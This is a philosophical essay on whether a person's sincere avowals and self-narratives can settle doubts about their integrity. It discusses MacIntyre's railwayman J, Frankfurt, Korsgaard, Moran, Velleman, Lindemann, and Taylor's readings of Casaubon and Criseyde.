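# Can an Agent's Sincerity and Self-Account Settle Doubts About Its Integrity?

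## The question and the terms it uses

In moral philosophy, integrity means having commitments and being true to them, so that a person's actions express one set of principles. People tend to question someone's integrity when the person's actions conflict with their words, or when a considerate neighbour turns out to be a ruthless employer. The person usually responds by explaining what they stand for and how their actions fit together, and often they are plainly sincere. Philosophers disagree about how much such an explanation should count in the person's favour.

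In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) described an imaginary railwayman called J. J lived in a society of sharply defined roles, which are social positions with their own duties and expectations. He had been taught that a good person does the duties of each role and stays out of what is not his concern. He was a father, the treasurer of his sports club and, in wartime, a non-commissioned officer. On the railways, he rose to schedule passenger and freight trains, monitor the drivers and cope with breakdowns. Early on he had been mildly curious about whether his trains carried commuters or holidaymakers, pig-iron or cattle. His superiors told him firmly to take no interest in such things, and he got into the habit of not noticing. He still had that habit when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to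 extermination camps. When people questioned him about this later, he answered, "I did not know. It was not for someone in my position to know." He said that he had done his duty and that nobody could charge him with moral failure.

MacIntyre stipulates that J was sincere, which rules out the simplest suspicion, that J knew and was lying. In his answer, J says what he knew and what his job required, implies that duty was the reason he never asked, and passes judgment on his own conduct. He believes all of this, but he is much better placed to say what he knew than why he stopped being curious, and his conduct is hardly his alone to judge.

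J's answer is a self-account, meaning what an agent says about its own commitments, reasons and history. A self-account told as a narrative is a self-story. An avowal is a single first-person statement of what one believes, intends or is committed to, such as "I believe in doing my duty".

### What integrity is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* entry, ordinary talk about integrity rests on two intuitions that are hard to combine. Integrity seems to be a relation people have to themselves, and it also seems to be connected to acting morally. Most accounts explain one of these intuitions well but the other poorly.

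On the integrated-self view, a person has integrity when the parts of their personality form a harmonious whole. The view is usually modeled on the work of Harry Frankfurt, although he was not writing about integrity as such. He held that people have desires about their own desires, and that wholly integrated people bring these levels of desire into harmony. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who wants both to study and to go to a party, and who endorses the first desire and rejects the second because they care more about success than fun.

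On the identity view, which philosophers associate with Bernard Williams, integrity depends only on the commitments that give a person's life its individual character. A person acts with integrity when they act from what is most deeply their own. Williams denied that integrity, understood this way, is a virtue, because it does not supply a motive as generosity does.

In Christine Korsgaard's self-constitution view, integrity is a condition of being an agent at all. Someone becomes a single agent, not just a collection of strivings, by acting on principles that their future self could also endorse on reflection.

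Cheshire Calhoun thinks these accounts of integrity are too private. She sees integrity as the social virtue of standing for something, which means holding to one's best judgment while respecting the judgment of other people who are also trying to work out what is worth doing.

In their encyclopedia entry, Damian Cox, Marguerite La Caze and Michael Levine treat integrity as a virtue made up of many traits. They place it between the traits that defeat it, with dogmatism, rigidity and fanaticism on one side and capriciousness, self-deception and hypocrisy on the other.

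Each account has difficult cases. The integrated-self view has trouble explaining what is lacking in a used-car salesman who is wholeheartedly devoted to getting the highest price and lies to customers without inner conflict. Other cases suggest that a person can have integrity without an integrated self. In the 1981 symposium *Integrity*, Gabriele Taylor holds that a person of integrity keeps the self intact. Raimond Gaita replies with the case of a man whom mental illness has robbed of any secure sense of his own past. The man works truthfully to recover it, loses what he has gained each time the delusions return, and starts again. Gaita finds full integrity in him, though nobody would naturally describe his life as unified.

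Calhoun's view handles fanatics better, because they lack proper respect for what others think, though the encyclopedia entry objects that this depends mostly on "proper respect", which remains obscure. Weithman (1995), in *Review of "Standing For Something"*, asked which community a person of integrity is supposed to address. Galileo's judgments mattered to people centuries later, but most of us would have to deceive ourselves to act as if ours would. Weithman also argued that standing by a false judgment, even blamelessly, does not display integrity.

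Nearly all of these accounts of integrity give self-knowledge a role. Fully identifying with a desire, in Frankfurt's sense, seems to involve knowing that one has it, not deceiving oneself about it, and usually acting on it. Critics of the identity view point out that people can hold faithfully to a false picture of themselves, and that we are unlikely to credit them with integrity for it. So an agent who claims integrity is also implicitly claiming that it understands itself accurately.

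### Three kinds of apparent inconsistency

*Integrity Matters* (Dunn, 2009) lists separate requirements of integrity, three of which correspond to things an observer might notice in an agent's conduct: a mismatch between values and behaviour, instability over time, and a change from one role to another.

The encyclopedia entry gives a good example of a mismatch between word and deed. Someone places great importance on writing a novel, puts it off for years with various excuses, and then gives up after one bad experience with the first chapter. One can feel that this person's integrity has suffered without thinking that writing a novel is a moral duty.

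Korsgaard discusses Derek Parfit's example of inconsistency over time, in which a young Russian nobleman plans to make a fortune and give it to people in need. He expects to see the plan as youthful folly by the time he is rich, so he asks his wife to promise that she will see the money given away even if he protests. Korsgaard thinks he is treating his future self as a stranger.

MacIntyre came across the third kind by accident in the 1970s, when he had a small part in a study of decision-making in the American electric power industry. Executives tended to answer substantially the same questions somewhat differently depending on whether they thought they were speaking as executives, as parents and heads of households, or as concerned citizens. They could consider reducing overall power consumption as consumers and citizens but not as executives, and they seemed unaware of the difference.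 MacIntyre calls this a mild case of compartmentalization, which in its full form means living by separate standards in separate roles, with no standpoint from which to compare them.

MacIntyre uses "integrity" for sameness of character across social settings and "constancy" for the steady pursuit of the same goods over time, while Dunn uses "integrity" for both. The choice of word matters less than the evidence each kind of doubt requires. One statement and one act are enough to raise a doubt about whether someone's deeds match their words, but a doubt about constancy requires a record of conduct over time. Inconsistency across roles is the hardest to catch, because in modern societies the people who know someone at work often don't know that person at home. The agent may be the only person present in every role, yet the power company executives were present in all of theirs and did not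 notice their own inconsistency.

J does not fit the first two patterns well, because he acted on his stated principles and never renounced them. Any incoherence in his life would have to be between his work in the scheduling office and the rest of his life, but MacIntyre does not describe how J behaved as a father or a neighbour.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a hospital manager tells her staff that honesty with patients comes before everything, and a month later keeps quiet when a patient asks about a worrying test result. Someone who doubts her could explain her silence in at least six ways.

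- Her principle calls for different acts in different circumstances. She thinks patients should hear whatever is reliable, and this result was still provisional. The clash is only apparent.
- She has changed her mind and had a reason for it, perhaps after seeing what early disclosure did to another patient. The reason is essential. Taylor's view is that people who drop a commitment whenever they feel like it never had one.
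- Her will was weak. She thought she ought to speak and could not face the conversation.
- She was shallowly sincere, a term that Taylor takes from the philosopher Herbert Fingarette. She meant the speech while she was giving it, but she does not act on it with any consistency.
- She deceives herself. She thinks of herself as an honest manager and protects that picture by avoiding the evidence against it, for instance by never reading the complaints.
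- She is a hypocrite. She knows that she has no such commitment and pretends to one because it makes a good impression.

The first two are compatible with integrity. The third is a failure, though one lapse hardly shows that a person has no integrity. The last three are more fundamental failures, because in each the commitment itself is missing.

The manager says that she did what she thinks is right, and she means it. Her sincere answer rules out hypocrisy, at least about this. It also rules out plain weakness of will, since weak-willed people, as Taylor describes them, know that they have failed by their own standards. It does not rule out shallow sincerity or self-deception. A manager in either condition could give the same answer, with the same conviction, as one who had followed a subtle principle.

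### Meaning it and being right

An agent's self-account raises two questions: whether the agent means it and whether it is true. They are easy to confuse, partly because philosophers have used "sincere" in ways that cover both.

Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, describes the orthodox definition of sincerity, held by John Searle and many others, on which an utterance is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind that the words express. Eriksson imagines Michael, who mistakenly believes that he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy" when asked about his tastes. Under the orthodox definition his utterance is not sincere, though he is doing his best to tell the truth about himself. Eriksson also imagines Sara, who believes she dislikes vanilla ice cream but in fact likes it. She professes to love it to get past the guards of a factory whose production she wants to stop. Her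 utterance counts as sincere under the definition, though she is trying to deceive the guards. People's intuitions about such cases differ, and Eriksson thinks the word "sincere" covers several conceptions. He does not conclude that the orthodox definition is simply wrong.

Another definition comes from *Problems of Sincerity* (Moran, 2005), which holds that people speak sincerely when they present themselves as they take themselves to be. Moran's example is a man with a repressed belief that he is a coward. If he says he is a coward while thinking he doesn't believe it, he speaks insincerely, even though his words match what he really believes. On this definition, a person can be sincere while being self-deceived or simply shallow, and a sincere statement is only as accurate as the speaker's self-knowledge.

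Moran's definition is more useful where integrity is in doubt. On the orthodox definition, a sincere avowal of a commitment guarantees that the commitment exists, so nobody could establish that the avowal was sincere without first finding out whether the commitment exists. On Moran's definition, an observer can establish that the avowal is sincere, for example from the speaker's manner or lack of any motive to lie, without yet knowing whether the commitment exists.

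The size of the gap between them in practice probably depends on the subject. Moran assumes that people are generally right about their own beliefs, and doubts that we would have a practice of telling one another things if they were not. That is reasonable for beliefs about trains or the weather, but knowing whether one will keep a commitment when it requires sacrifice, or why one stopped asking questions years ago, is a different kind of self-knowledge.

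### Where the positions part

Some philosophers would say that an avowal is more than a true or false report. Frankfurt held that a person makes a desire fully their own by deciding without reservation to stand behind it. If so, perhaps saying "this is what I stand for" can also help to make it true. Taylor denies that saying so is enough, even when the speaker means it. How much weight an agent's own word deserves depends most on whether an avowal helps to make a commitment real.

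Other disputes concern what agents can know about themselves. J believed that duty explained his lack of curiosity. If people generally know their own reasons, his belief deserves considerable weight. Cottingham, in *Integrity and Fragmentation*, draws on psychoanalysis to argue that self-awareness requires a complex process of self-discovery. If so, a sincere person who has not gone through that process may give an unreliable account of their own reasons.

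Writers also disagree about what varied conduct shows, and Dunn quotes two earlier views. Dobel thought that people of integrity can give persuasive accounts of how the dimensions of their lives fit together, which suggests that variety may be harmless if there is a good explanation for it. Solomon observed that a single action may betray a lack of integrity, while no number of actions will definitively establish its presence. If Solomon is right, someone defending a person's integrity can never settle the matter by pointing to conduct.

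Roles raise a separate difficulty, because doing each one properly involves behaving somewhat differently. According to the encyclopedia entry, what we can fairly expect of people depends partly on the roles they have agreed to perform, and integrity may look different in different professions. MacIntyre, who rejects J's defence, thinks integrity sets inflexible limits on how far a person will adapt to any role.

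## The view that an agent's sincere word and story decide

It is natural to think that people's sincere accounts of themselves should settle doubts about their integrity, since they spend more time with themselves than anyone else does and only they can decide what they will stand for. In its strongest form, the view is that once we know people are sincere, we should accept what they say about the principles they act on and how their acts fit together. Rousseau wrote his *Confessions* in something like this spirit, but the best arguments for the view come from recent philosophy of action.

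### Which principle lies behind an act

The simplest argument is that conduct usually fits more than one principle. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre imagines that we see a man digging and ask what he is doing. He might be gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, or doing all of these at once. To find out which matters most to him, we have to know what he would do if things were different. If he is digging mainly for his wife's sake, he will probably stop when she loses interest in the garden. He can probably tell us this, though we can't see it by watching him dig.

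The hospital manager who kept quiet about a worrying test result raises the same problem. Her silence fits a principle of telling patients only what is reliable, but it fits equally well with a policy of never saying anything that might lead to a complaint. The obvious next step is to ask her why she kept quiet.

Agents can also explain how they rank their principles. *Integrity, Commitment, and a Coherent Self* (von Eschenbach, 2012) develops Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who strongly opposes biological warfare and has a family to support. Someone offers him a job researching biological weapons. Whether he accepts or refuses, an observer who knows about both commitments could accuse him of inconsistency. But if George cares more about pacifism than about providing for his family through this job, his refusal is consistent, and he is the person most likely to know how he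 ranks the two.

However, people can easily invent a ranking of their principles after they act. Suppose George refuses this job, takes a better-paid weapons job a year later and explains that his family now comes first. If he can reorder his principles after every act, his ranking explains nothing. It has to rule out some conduct, which is why von Eschenbach also requires George to act consistently with it. The argument also assumes that people know what moved them. But according to *Stories as evidence*, people who lack access to their motives tend to offer plausible reasons that could not have moved them.

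### Deciding what one stands for

A more ambitious argument is that agents make the commitments they report, and that avowing a commitment can be part of making it.

Frankfurt's theory of levels of desire explains how this might work. Desires for things like whisky or sleep are first-order, and desires about those desires are second-order. Frankfurt called someone who simply acts on the strongest desire of the moment a "wanton". *The Unity of Identity* (Zillmer 2008) gives the example of a person who wants whisky and also wants to be sober. She may admit that both desires are hers while wanting only the desire for sobriety to move her.

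Second-order desires can also conflict. The person in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example who put studying before a party might also fear that pursuing success ruthlessly will make them boring. They could appeal to a third-order desire, but that might conflict with another, and so on without end. Frankfurt thought that a decision could end the series. When a person endorses a desire without reservation, "the decision determines what the person really wants." Until they decide, what they really want is unsettled, so they cannot report it and no one else can discover it.

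Frankfurt called the result wholeheartedness. Wholehearted people have no unresolved conflict between desires for and against the same thing, or between desires for things that cannot go together. They may still have contrary feelings. Zillmer imagines a woman who wants to marry Jorge, who is shorter than she is, but has an aversion to shorter partners. She thinks the aversion comes from norms of feminine submission that she rejects. She can't ignore it, but she does not identify with it, so it does not make her ambivalent about marrying him. An observer who saw her hesitate might wrongly conclude that she was ambivalent, and her own account would correct that mistake.

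This gives the agent's word real authority, but the hospital manager could easily say that she has disowned her fear of complaints and still act on it every week. Identifying with a desire, in Frankfurt's sense, seems to include usually acting on it, so feeling no reservation when she decided to put honesty first is not enough to make her decision wholehearted.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran makes a related argument about belief. Suppose someone asks a farmer whether she believes it will rain tomorrow. She settles what she believes by looking at the sky and the forecast, not by reviewing her own recent behaviour for signs that she expects rain.

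Moran argues that a person can tell whether she believes it will rain by looking at the sky because her belief depends on her own assessment of the reasons. When she concludes that it will rain, she comes to believe it. He contrasts her with a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed by someone in her family. When the patient considers how that person has actually treated her, she may find no betrayal. She then knows about her feeling only as she might know about a stranger's, so she can report it but cannot endorse it.

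If we extend Moran's argument to commitments, the hospital manager can settle whether she is committed to honesty by considering whether patients ought to hear the truth. If she concludes that they ought to, and resolves to tell them, she has taken on a commitment. An onlooker who objects that her record suggests otherwise has answered a different question, because she was making up her mind, which nobody else can do for her. This is probably the best reason for treating an avowal as more than just another piece of evidence.

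### The Russian nobleman

A commitment also has to last. Derek Parfit argued that no deep fact makes a person identical with whoever will later occupy their body, so what a person avows today seems to bind their later conduct only weakly. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies that even if Parfit is right, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time. They have many desires but only one body to act with, and most of what they want to do takes years. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, quote her conclusion: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

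Her use of Parfit's young Russian nobleman shows what this requires. In Parfit's own version, the young man expects to inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. He signs a document that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to give it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the later man as somebody else.

Suppose that years later the husband, now middle-aged, asks his wife to release him. He says he was naive and now believes in keeping the estate together for their children. He is as sincere as he was at twenty-five. If his sincere word decides what he stands for, she has two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. The young man tried to avoid the problem by disowning his older self in advance, but in Korsgaard's view this means giving up on being a single agent.

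Korsgaard thinks he should have based his plan on a categorical principle, such as "people in need have a claim on wealth like mine", which applies whatever he wants. A hypothetical principle, such as "if I want to help the poor, I should give away my land", gives him no reason to act once he has stopped wanting to help them. If he adopts the plan on a categorical principle, his older self can think the matter through again and reach the same conclusion for the same reason. He still has to trust himself to do so. She accepts this risk and thinks that integrity comes from taking it.

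If Korsgaard is right, the young man's declaration can be much more than a forecast, because it can give his wife a principle to hold him to later. But she cannot tell from his sincerity whether he has grasped such a principle or is only full of youthful enthusiasm, since he would speak with the same conviction in either case. She will learn more when he is rich, though even then she will have to ask why he changed his mind. If he had discovered that gifts of land were ruining the peasants who received them, he could abandon the plan and still keep the principle.

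Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) rejects Korsgaard's claim that to form an intention, people must identify with a principle that they expect to guide them when the time comes. If Hinchman is right, the nobleman may intend to give the land away despite his doubts about himself. His word would then be good evidence of his intention but, by his own admission, poor evidence of what he will do.

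### Living by a story

Agents usually defend themselves by telling a story rather than just stating a principle, and several philosophers think stories give a life its unity. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre argues that a human life has the unity of a narrative that runs from birth to death. The person living it searches for what is good and learns more about what that is along the way. He thinks an act such as digging makes sense only as an episode in such a history.

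MacIntyre gives agents only partial control over their own stories, so his account offers less support for letting the agent's story decide than it may seem to. He thinks people are only co-authors of their stories, because they enter a world they did not design and play parts in other people's stories. He also thinks that being the subject of a life story means having to account for it when others ask.

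David Velleman comes closer to making the agent's story decisive. In an essay in *Self to Self* (Velleman 2020), he starts from a robot that Daniel Dennett imagined, which produces a running story about a character called Gilbert. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes an attack on Gilbert. Dennett concludes that the self is a useful fiction, like Gilbert. Velleman points out that a robot clever enough to make its story fit its life could also act to fit its story. For example, it could say that it was going into the closet and then go there.

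Suppose Gilbert's batteries are low and a professor wants a book from the library. One program is pushing him towards the supply closet and another towards the library. If neither is much stronger, he can settle the matter by saying "I'm heading for the library", because he tends to do what he has said he will do. His statement is true partly because he made it. Velleman thinks people do this all the time. For example, someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and saying so prompts them to leave.

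Velleman finds some support for this in psychology. In a 1987 study by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues, the share of people who predicted that they would vote was far higher than the average turnout. Those people also voted at a higher rate than average, and Velleman infers that many of them voted because they had said they would.

A story has this power only within limits. As Velleman says, "I'm leaving" will not move someone whose reasons for staying are too strong, and that person then shows weakness of will. Someone who was going to leave anyway does not need to say it. Between these two cases, people have some freedom to invent what they do next, but the commitments that put integrity in question tend to fall outside that range. A manager who dreads a conversation with a patient has a strong motive to avoid it, and telling herself that she is an honest person may not be enough to overcome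 that motive.

Velleman also describes a person's self-image as the criterion of their integrity, because it represents the unified personality they have to be true to. One of his own examples suggests that this can't be the whole of integrity. In a 1945 book, the psychologist Prescott Lecky described bright students who stayed poor spellers despite years of tutoring. He thought that such a student had accepted that he was a poor speller and misspelled words to be true to that idea of himself, which was also why he refused to be a thief. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated but hopes there is some truth in the theory. If there is, a person can be faithful to a self-image that doesn't deserve loyalty.

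A person's story can also closely match their conduct when they are deeply disunified. Dennett discusses Sybil, the patient in a famous and much disputed case of multiple personality. On Velleman's reading, her behaviour always matched the personality whose story she was telling at the time. In his view, people tell many small, disconnected stories about themselves, and the narrator makes them self-governing when they act, but he does not claim that it unifies a whole life. His view therefore leaves open whether someone whose conduct differs between home and work has integrity.

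### Tests for a self-story

Philosophers who think stories make people who they are don't accept every story. Marya Schechtman sets two conditions for a self-story. The person must be able to articulate it, at least in part, by explaining why they act, think and feel as they do. It must also fit reality, so it cannot rest on gross factual errors or resist all contrary evidence.

Critics have objected to both conditions. Mackenzie and Poltera discuss Schechtman's example of a man whose behaviour towards his brother is plainly hostile, though he is unaware of any hostility. Schechtman counts the hostility as part of his story, but as less his own than the parts he can articulate. Mackenzie and Poltera think this gives too much weight to self-knowledge, because the hostility may be central to who the man is even though he does not govern it. Their view is the better one for judging integrity,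 because Schechtman's would let people make their worst conduct less their own just by failing to notice it.

Their other main example is Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia who wrote a memoir of her illness. When unwell, she sometimes believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. The belief fails the reality condition, so Schechtman would exclude it from Saks's self-story. Mackenzie and Poltera agree that the belief's content doesn't belong there, but argue that the story should include the fact that she has such delusions. Saks could give an accurate account of herself only after she accepted that the illness was part of her life. Plantikow (2008) objects more generally, in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the interpretation needed to say what is real.

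Hilde Lindemann offers more detailed tests. She sees an identity as a web of stories that a person and others tell about what matters most in that person's life. In *Damaged Identities, Narrative Repair* (2001), she looks for three marks of a credible story. It should have explanatory force, meaning that it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. It should correlate with action, meaning that the person behaves as the story would lead one to expect. And it should have heft, meaning that it concerns important things in the person's life. In *What Child Is This?*, Lindemann gives an example of a story that fails. If she thinks of herself as a good driver but has received four traffic citations in six months, other people have reason to doubt her.

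To apply these tests to the hospital manager, suppose she defends her silence with a story. When she was a young nurse, a doctor told her father he was dying, based on a provisional scan. The scan turned out to be wrong, but by then he had sold his house. Ever since, she has given patients reliable results at once and kept provisional ones to herself.

She can articulate this story easily, and it explains both her speech about honesty and her silence. To see whether it fits reality, we would check that the test result was provisional, and perhaps that the incident with the scan happened. Plantikow's complaint has some force here, because hospital staff may disagree about when a result becomes reliable, though the date the laboratory confirmed it is less open to interpretation.

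Now suppose her colleagues remember that she passed on other provisional results the same afternoon when they were encouraging and held back only the worrying ones. Her story lacks explanatory force because it cannot explain this difference, which a fear of difficult conversations explains well. If she also left this patient waiting for a week after the laboratory confirmed the result, her story does not correlate with her actions either, though she might still sincerely believe it.

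If she had instead held back good and bad provisional results alike, and telephoned the patient within an hour of the confirmation, the heft of her story would depend on how much honesty matters in the rest of her life. If she had once risked her job to make the hospital admit its mistakes to patients, the story would have plenty of heft. If honesty came up only in one speech to the staff, her account could be true and still tell us little about her. Lindemann (2020) points out in *Counter the Counterstory* that a story about a person can get the proportions wrong without being false.

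Apart from articulation, each of these tests needs evidence that the manager does not control. This is a serious concession for anyone who wants the agent's own story to decide, but it does not mean that outsiders' stories should automatically win. Lindemann describes a white police officer who sees a black teenager driving his mother's BMW and takes him for a thief or a drug dealer. The boy, not the officer, is right about who he is. Facts limit what other people can credibly say about a person just as much as what the person can say, and here the mother can supply them.

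### People who have no story

Galen Strawson doubts that people need a life story. He distinguishes the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories from the claim that they ought to, and he rejects both, though he thinks most academics accept them.

Strawson distinguishes "Diachronics" from "Episodics". Diachronics think of the self they now experience as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future. Episodics, among whom he includes himself, do not, though they know that they are the same human being who, for example, went to a certain school. He insists that Episodics can keep promises, take responsibility for what they did and be loyal friends. He also warns that "the more you recall, retell, narrate yourself, the further you risk moving away" from an accurate understanding of yourself.

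Mackenzie and Poltera base their reply on Saks's memoir. During psychotic episodes, Saks lost any sense of how one moment led to the next and felt cut off from her past and from other people, which caused her great suffering. Mackenzie and Poltera think this is what a truly episodic life is like. They also deny that anyone can learn the truth about themselves without interpretation, because memory is always partly reconstruction.

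Mackenzie and Poltera's point about memory is fair, but Saks's case is weaker evidence against Strawson than they suggest. Strawson is describing people who can remember their past, form long-term intentions and act on them, and Saks could do little of this when she was ill. Mackenzie and Poltera argue that Strawson's Episodics must have these abilities, and that his account of Episodics is hard to reconcile with this. They may be right, but people seem to need the ability to keep track of their lives, and someone could have that without ever thinking of their life as a story.

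Some positions fall in between. Roth (2025), in *From Ricoeur Back to Heidegger on Narrative and Self-Understanding*, draws on Heidegger to argue that people's sense of their lives already has a narrative form, though usually an implicit one. They need not turn it into an explicit story, and doing so may distort it. *Stories and Selves* raises a different problem, that an event's meaning in a story depends on how the story ends, so a life story makes a person's identity depend on things that have not happened yet. Labels and metaphors, such as thinking of oneself as a teacher, can also guide action without this problem.

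So a person who answers an accusation with a shrug, or only with "I gave my word", may have as much integrity as someone who can give a polished account of their life. And if such accounts can distort, giving one fluently is weak evidence of integrity.

### Making a commitment and keeping it

The best arguments for the agent's authority concern making up one's mind. Integrity also requires being true to a commitment afterwards, and nobody can do that just by avowing it. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop but feels his resolution disappear as he approaches the table. He cannot rely on yesterday's resolution, because it will hold only as long as he goes on resolving. When he asks himself whether he will gamble tonight, he can properly answer by deciding not to, but if he consults his long record of relapses instead, he may just be looking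 for an excuse.

A friend whom the gambler asks for a loan has a different problem. The friend cannot decide for the gambler whether to stop, and has good reason to look at his record. The friend may be right to refuse the loan even if the gambler is right to say "I've stopped".

First-person authority is also much weaker over character than over present belief. The hospital manager can find out whether she believes patients should hear the truth just by thinking about patients, but whether she is an honest person depends on what she has done on many occasions, some of which she has probably forgotten. To judge her honesty, she has to look at the evidence like anyone else, and she has more reason than most to hope for a particular answer. A person can believe a flattering picture of themselves for decades, as the scholar Casaubon does in *Middlemarch*. Velleman would add that self-images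 are partly self-fulfilling, since thinking of oneself as shy can help to make one shy. But if thinking of herself as honest makes someone honest, it does so by leading her to tell the truth more often, which other people can check.

Past motives are similar. J, MacIntyre's railwayman, said it had not been his place to know what his trains carried. Thinking about a scheduler's duties can settle for him whether he now believes that, but it cannot settle why he stopped being curious years earlier.

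A more modest version of the view would give agents special authority over what they are now committed to, but none over whether they have kept to it. This seems largely right. It explains why we should usually ask people what they stand for before we judge them, and why it is disrespectful to treat a considered decision as a mere symptom. But doubts about integrity are mostly about whether people have kept to their commitments, and the modest view gives the agent's word no special authority on that question.

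### The wholehearted swindler

The view faces a further objection even when the agent's account is completely accurate. The used-car salesman who lies without inner conflict has the wholeheartedness that Frankfurt describes. If he were candid, he could say exactly what he stands for. His story would explain his conduct better than any rival, fit everything he does, and have heft, since selling is his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would still not be tempted to say he had exemplary integrity. The philosopher Lynne McFall makes a similar point about a man called Harold, whose great aim is to win approval. Nobody could seriously praise his integrity in pursuing it.

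One response is to accept that integrity has little moral content. Von Eschenbach describes two politicians, one deeply committed to legalizing euthanasia and the other to preventing it, and argues that both can have integrity if they act on their principles. That is plausible, but he stipulates that both deal honestly with other people. The salesman does not, and this difference very likely matters to whether he has integrity.

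Korsgaard would say that the salesman fails to be a unified agent, because he has no principle that he could endorse at all times and on full reflection. As Garnett explains her view, the principles of practical reason, including basic moral principles, are part of what it is to act, so anyone who tries to act is already trying to follow them. David Enoch objects that the salesman could do without this kind of agency and settle for what Enoch calls "shmagency", which would let him get things done without committing to any universal principles. Korsgaard has to reply that nobody can opt out of agency, and that claim remains in dispute.

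The encyclopedia also reports Alfred Archer's suggestion that an integrated self is valuable whether or not we call it integrity, because integrated people tend to be better and more effective moral agents. That may be true of most people, but the salesman's integration makes him more effective at cheating. If he told a customer that he would say anything to sell a car, his account of himself would be sincere and accurate, and it would give the customer good reason to doubt what he said about the car.

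## The view that sincerity can go with a lack of integrity

The wholehearted car salesman could describe himself accurately, but other people are just as sincere when they describe their principles and are wrong about them. Gabriele Taylor and Raimond Gaita discussed such people in their 1981 symposium, and both thought that someone can be entirely sincere in an avowal and still lack integrity. Taylor thought such a person lacks a unified self, while Gaita thought a person could have integrity without one, provided they faced their life seriously and truthfully.

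### Why being committed includes acting

Taylor begins with the idea that people of integrity are true to their commitments. She argues that no one can take on a commitment without keeping it at all, because being committed already requires being true to the commitment to some extent. On her view, someone who announces that honesty comes first but never acts on it never had a commitment to honesty to betray.

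If she is right, no avowal, however sincere, can establish a commitment by itself. A commitment may start with a decision, but whether a decision started one depends partly on what the person does next.

The words "to some extent" matter because nobody could break a commitment if having one required perfect fidelity. Taylor sets no threshold. Suppose a man resolves to visit his mother every Sunday and goes about one week in three. Taylor would look at his reasons for staying away to decide whether he has a commitment that he often fails to keep or only a pleasant intention, because the number of visits can't settle this. He may well be committed if he stays away when his children are ill, but he probably isn't if he stays away whenever he doesn't feel like going and sees nothing wrong with that.

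### Four ways to lack integrity

Of the four kinds of people Taylor describes as lacking integrity, only hypocrites are insincere, and they know it. They may act exactly as a committed person would, but they do so to look committed, and only when they need to make an impression. A hypocritical manager might disclose one mistake at a public inquiry and hide the next when nobody is watching.

Shallowly sincere people believe what they say. Some make promises in a burst of enthusiasm and soon forget them. Others adapt to their surroundings, sincerely expressing one conviction at work and an incompatible one among friends. They can look like hypocrites, whose conduct also changes with the company, but they sometimes act for the right reasons and don't know that they are inconsistent. Taylor says that the evidence is there for all to see and that they are blind to it. The claim that everyone can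 see it is probably too strong for people who change with their surroundings, because few onlookers hear them speak in more than one role, as with MacIntyre's power company executives.

Weak-willed people have commitments, and they know when they fail to keep them. They act on reasons they consider insufficient, often because the right act is difficult or because they have let someone manoeuvre them into a position they never wanted. They may mislead people without intending to. They are sincere when they state their principles, and if asked about a lapse, they at least know the true answer.

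Taylor regards self-deception as the fundamental case because it combines features of the other cases. Self-deceived people give others a false picture of themselves, as hypocrites do, but they believe it. They are as blind to the evidence as shallowly sincere people, and they act on reasons they would reject if they thought clearly. They also work at staying ignorant, which can make their conduct look steady for years.

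### Casaubon's scholarship

Taylor's main example of self-deception is Mr Casaubon in Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who believes, as his neighbours do, that he has built his life around scholarship. He avoids other scholars in his field and does not read their work. He has refused to learn German, though Germans have done much of the important research. He marries Dorothea largely because he expects her to admire him. Will Ladislaw tells Dorothea that Casaubon "deafened himself in that direction" and had to force himself to read even a Latin treatise because a German had written it. Ladislaw wants to belittle Casaubon and is not impartial, but whether Casaubon reads German is easy to check.

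Taylor's argument rests on Casaubon's reasons for acting. If he were committed to scholarship, he would act mostly to produce a scholarly work, and nobody with that aim would ignore the leading research. Judging only by his behaviour, we would have to conclude that by "being scholarly" he means working alone and disregarding evidence, a definition he himself would reject. He sincerely values scholarship but no longer pursues it.

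In other respects Casaubon is a man of his word. Taylor finds it unthinkable that he would cheat his tradesmen or break a promise. The tradesmen could truthfully vouch for his honesty with them, but we couldn't learn from their reference whether he is a scholar.

How much he knows is less clear. Taylor says he is blind to the evidence, but Eliot describes him struggling against "confused murmurs" of doubt, and resenting his wife as a "cruel outward accuser" when she says aloud what he has half heard in himself. Philosophers disagree about how self-deception works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Donald Davidson thought that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs and keep them apart. Alfred Mele thinks they usually hold only the welcome belief, because wanting it to be true has biased how they gather and interpret evidence. Herbert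 Fingarette thought that they avoid spelling out to themselves what they are doing, because it threatens their picture of who they are.

On Mele's account, Casaubon is straightforwardly sincere when he presents himself as a scholar, while on Davidson's he is reporting one of two things he believes. Someone who doubts him doesn't have to choose between these accounts, because the evidence of self-deception is much the same on both. Casaubon avoids just the research that could show his work to be worthless, whereas a merely careless scholar would overlook helpful research about as often as unwelcome research.

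### Criseyde's second vow

People can also lose touch with their own past. Taylor thinks a person whose self is intact is under the "due" influence of the past, a phrase she takes from the philosopher Richard Wollheim. The past can have too much influence, as when one memory becomes an obsession, or too little, as when a person does not let an important event affect them at all.

Taylor's example is Criseyde in Chaucer's *Troilus and Criseyde*, who swears lasting love to Troilus in the besieged city of Troy. When the Trojans exchange her for a prisoner, she goes to the Greek camp, promising Troilus that she will return in ten days. Instead, she accepts her Greek escort Diomede and vows to be true to him. Taylor argues that Criseyde still thinks of herself as a faithful woman, but can do so only by blotting out her life with Troilus. In Taylor's view, Criseyde keeps her experiences in separate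 compartments, and her self is no longer whole.

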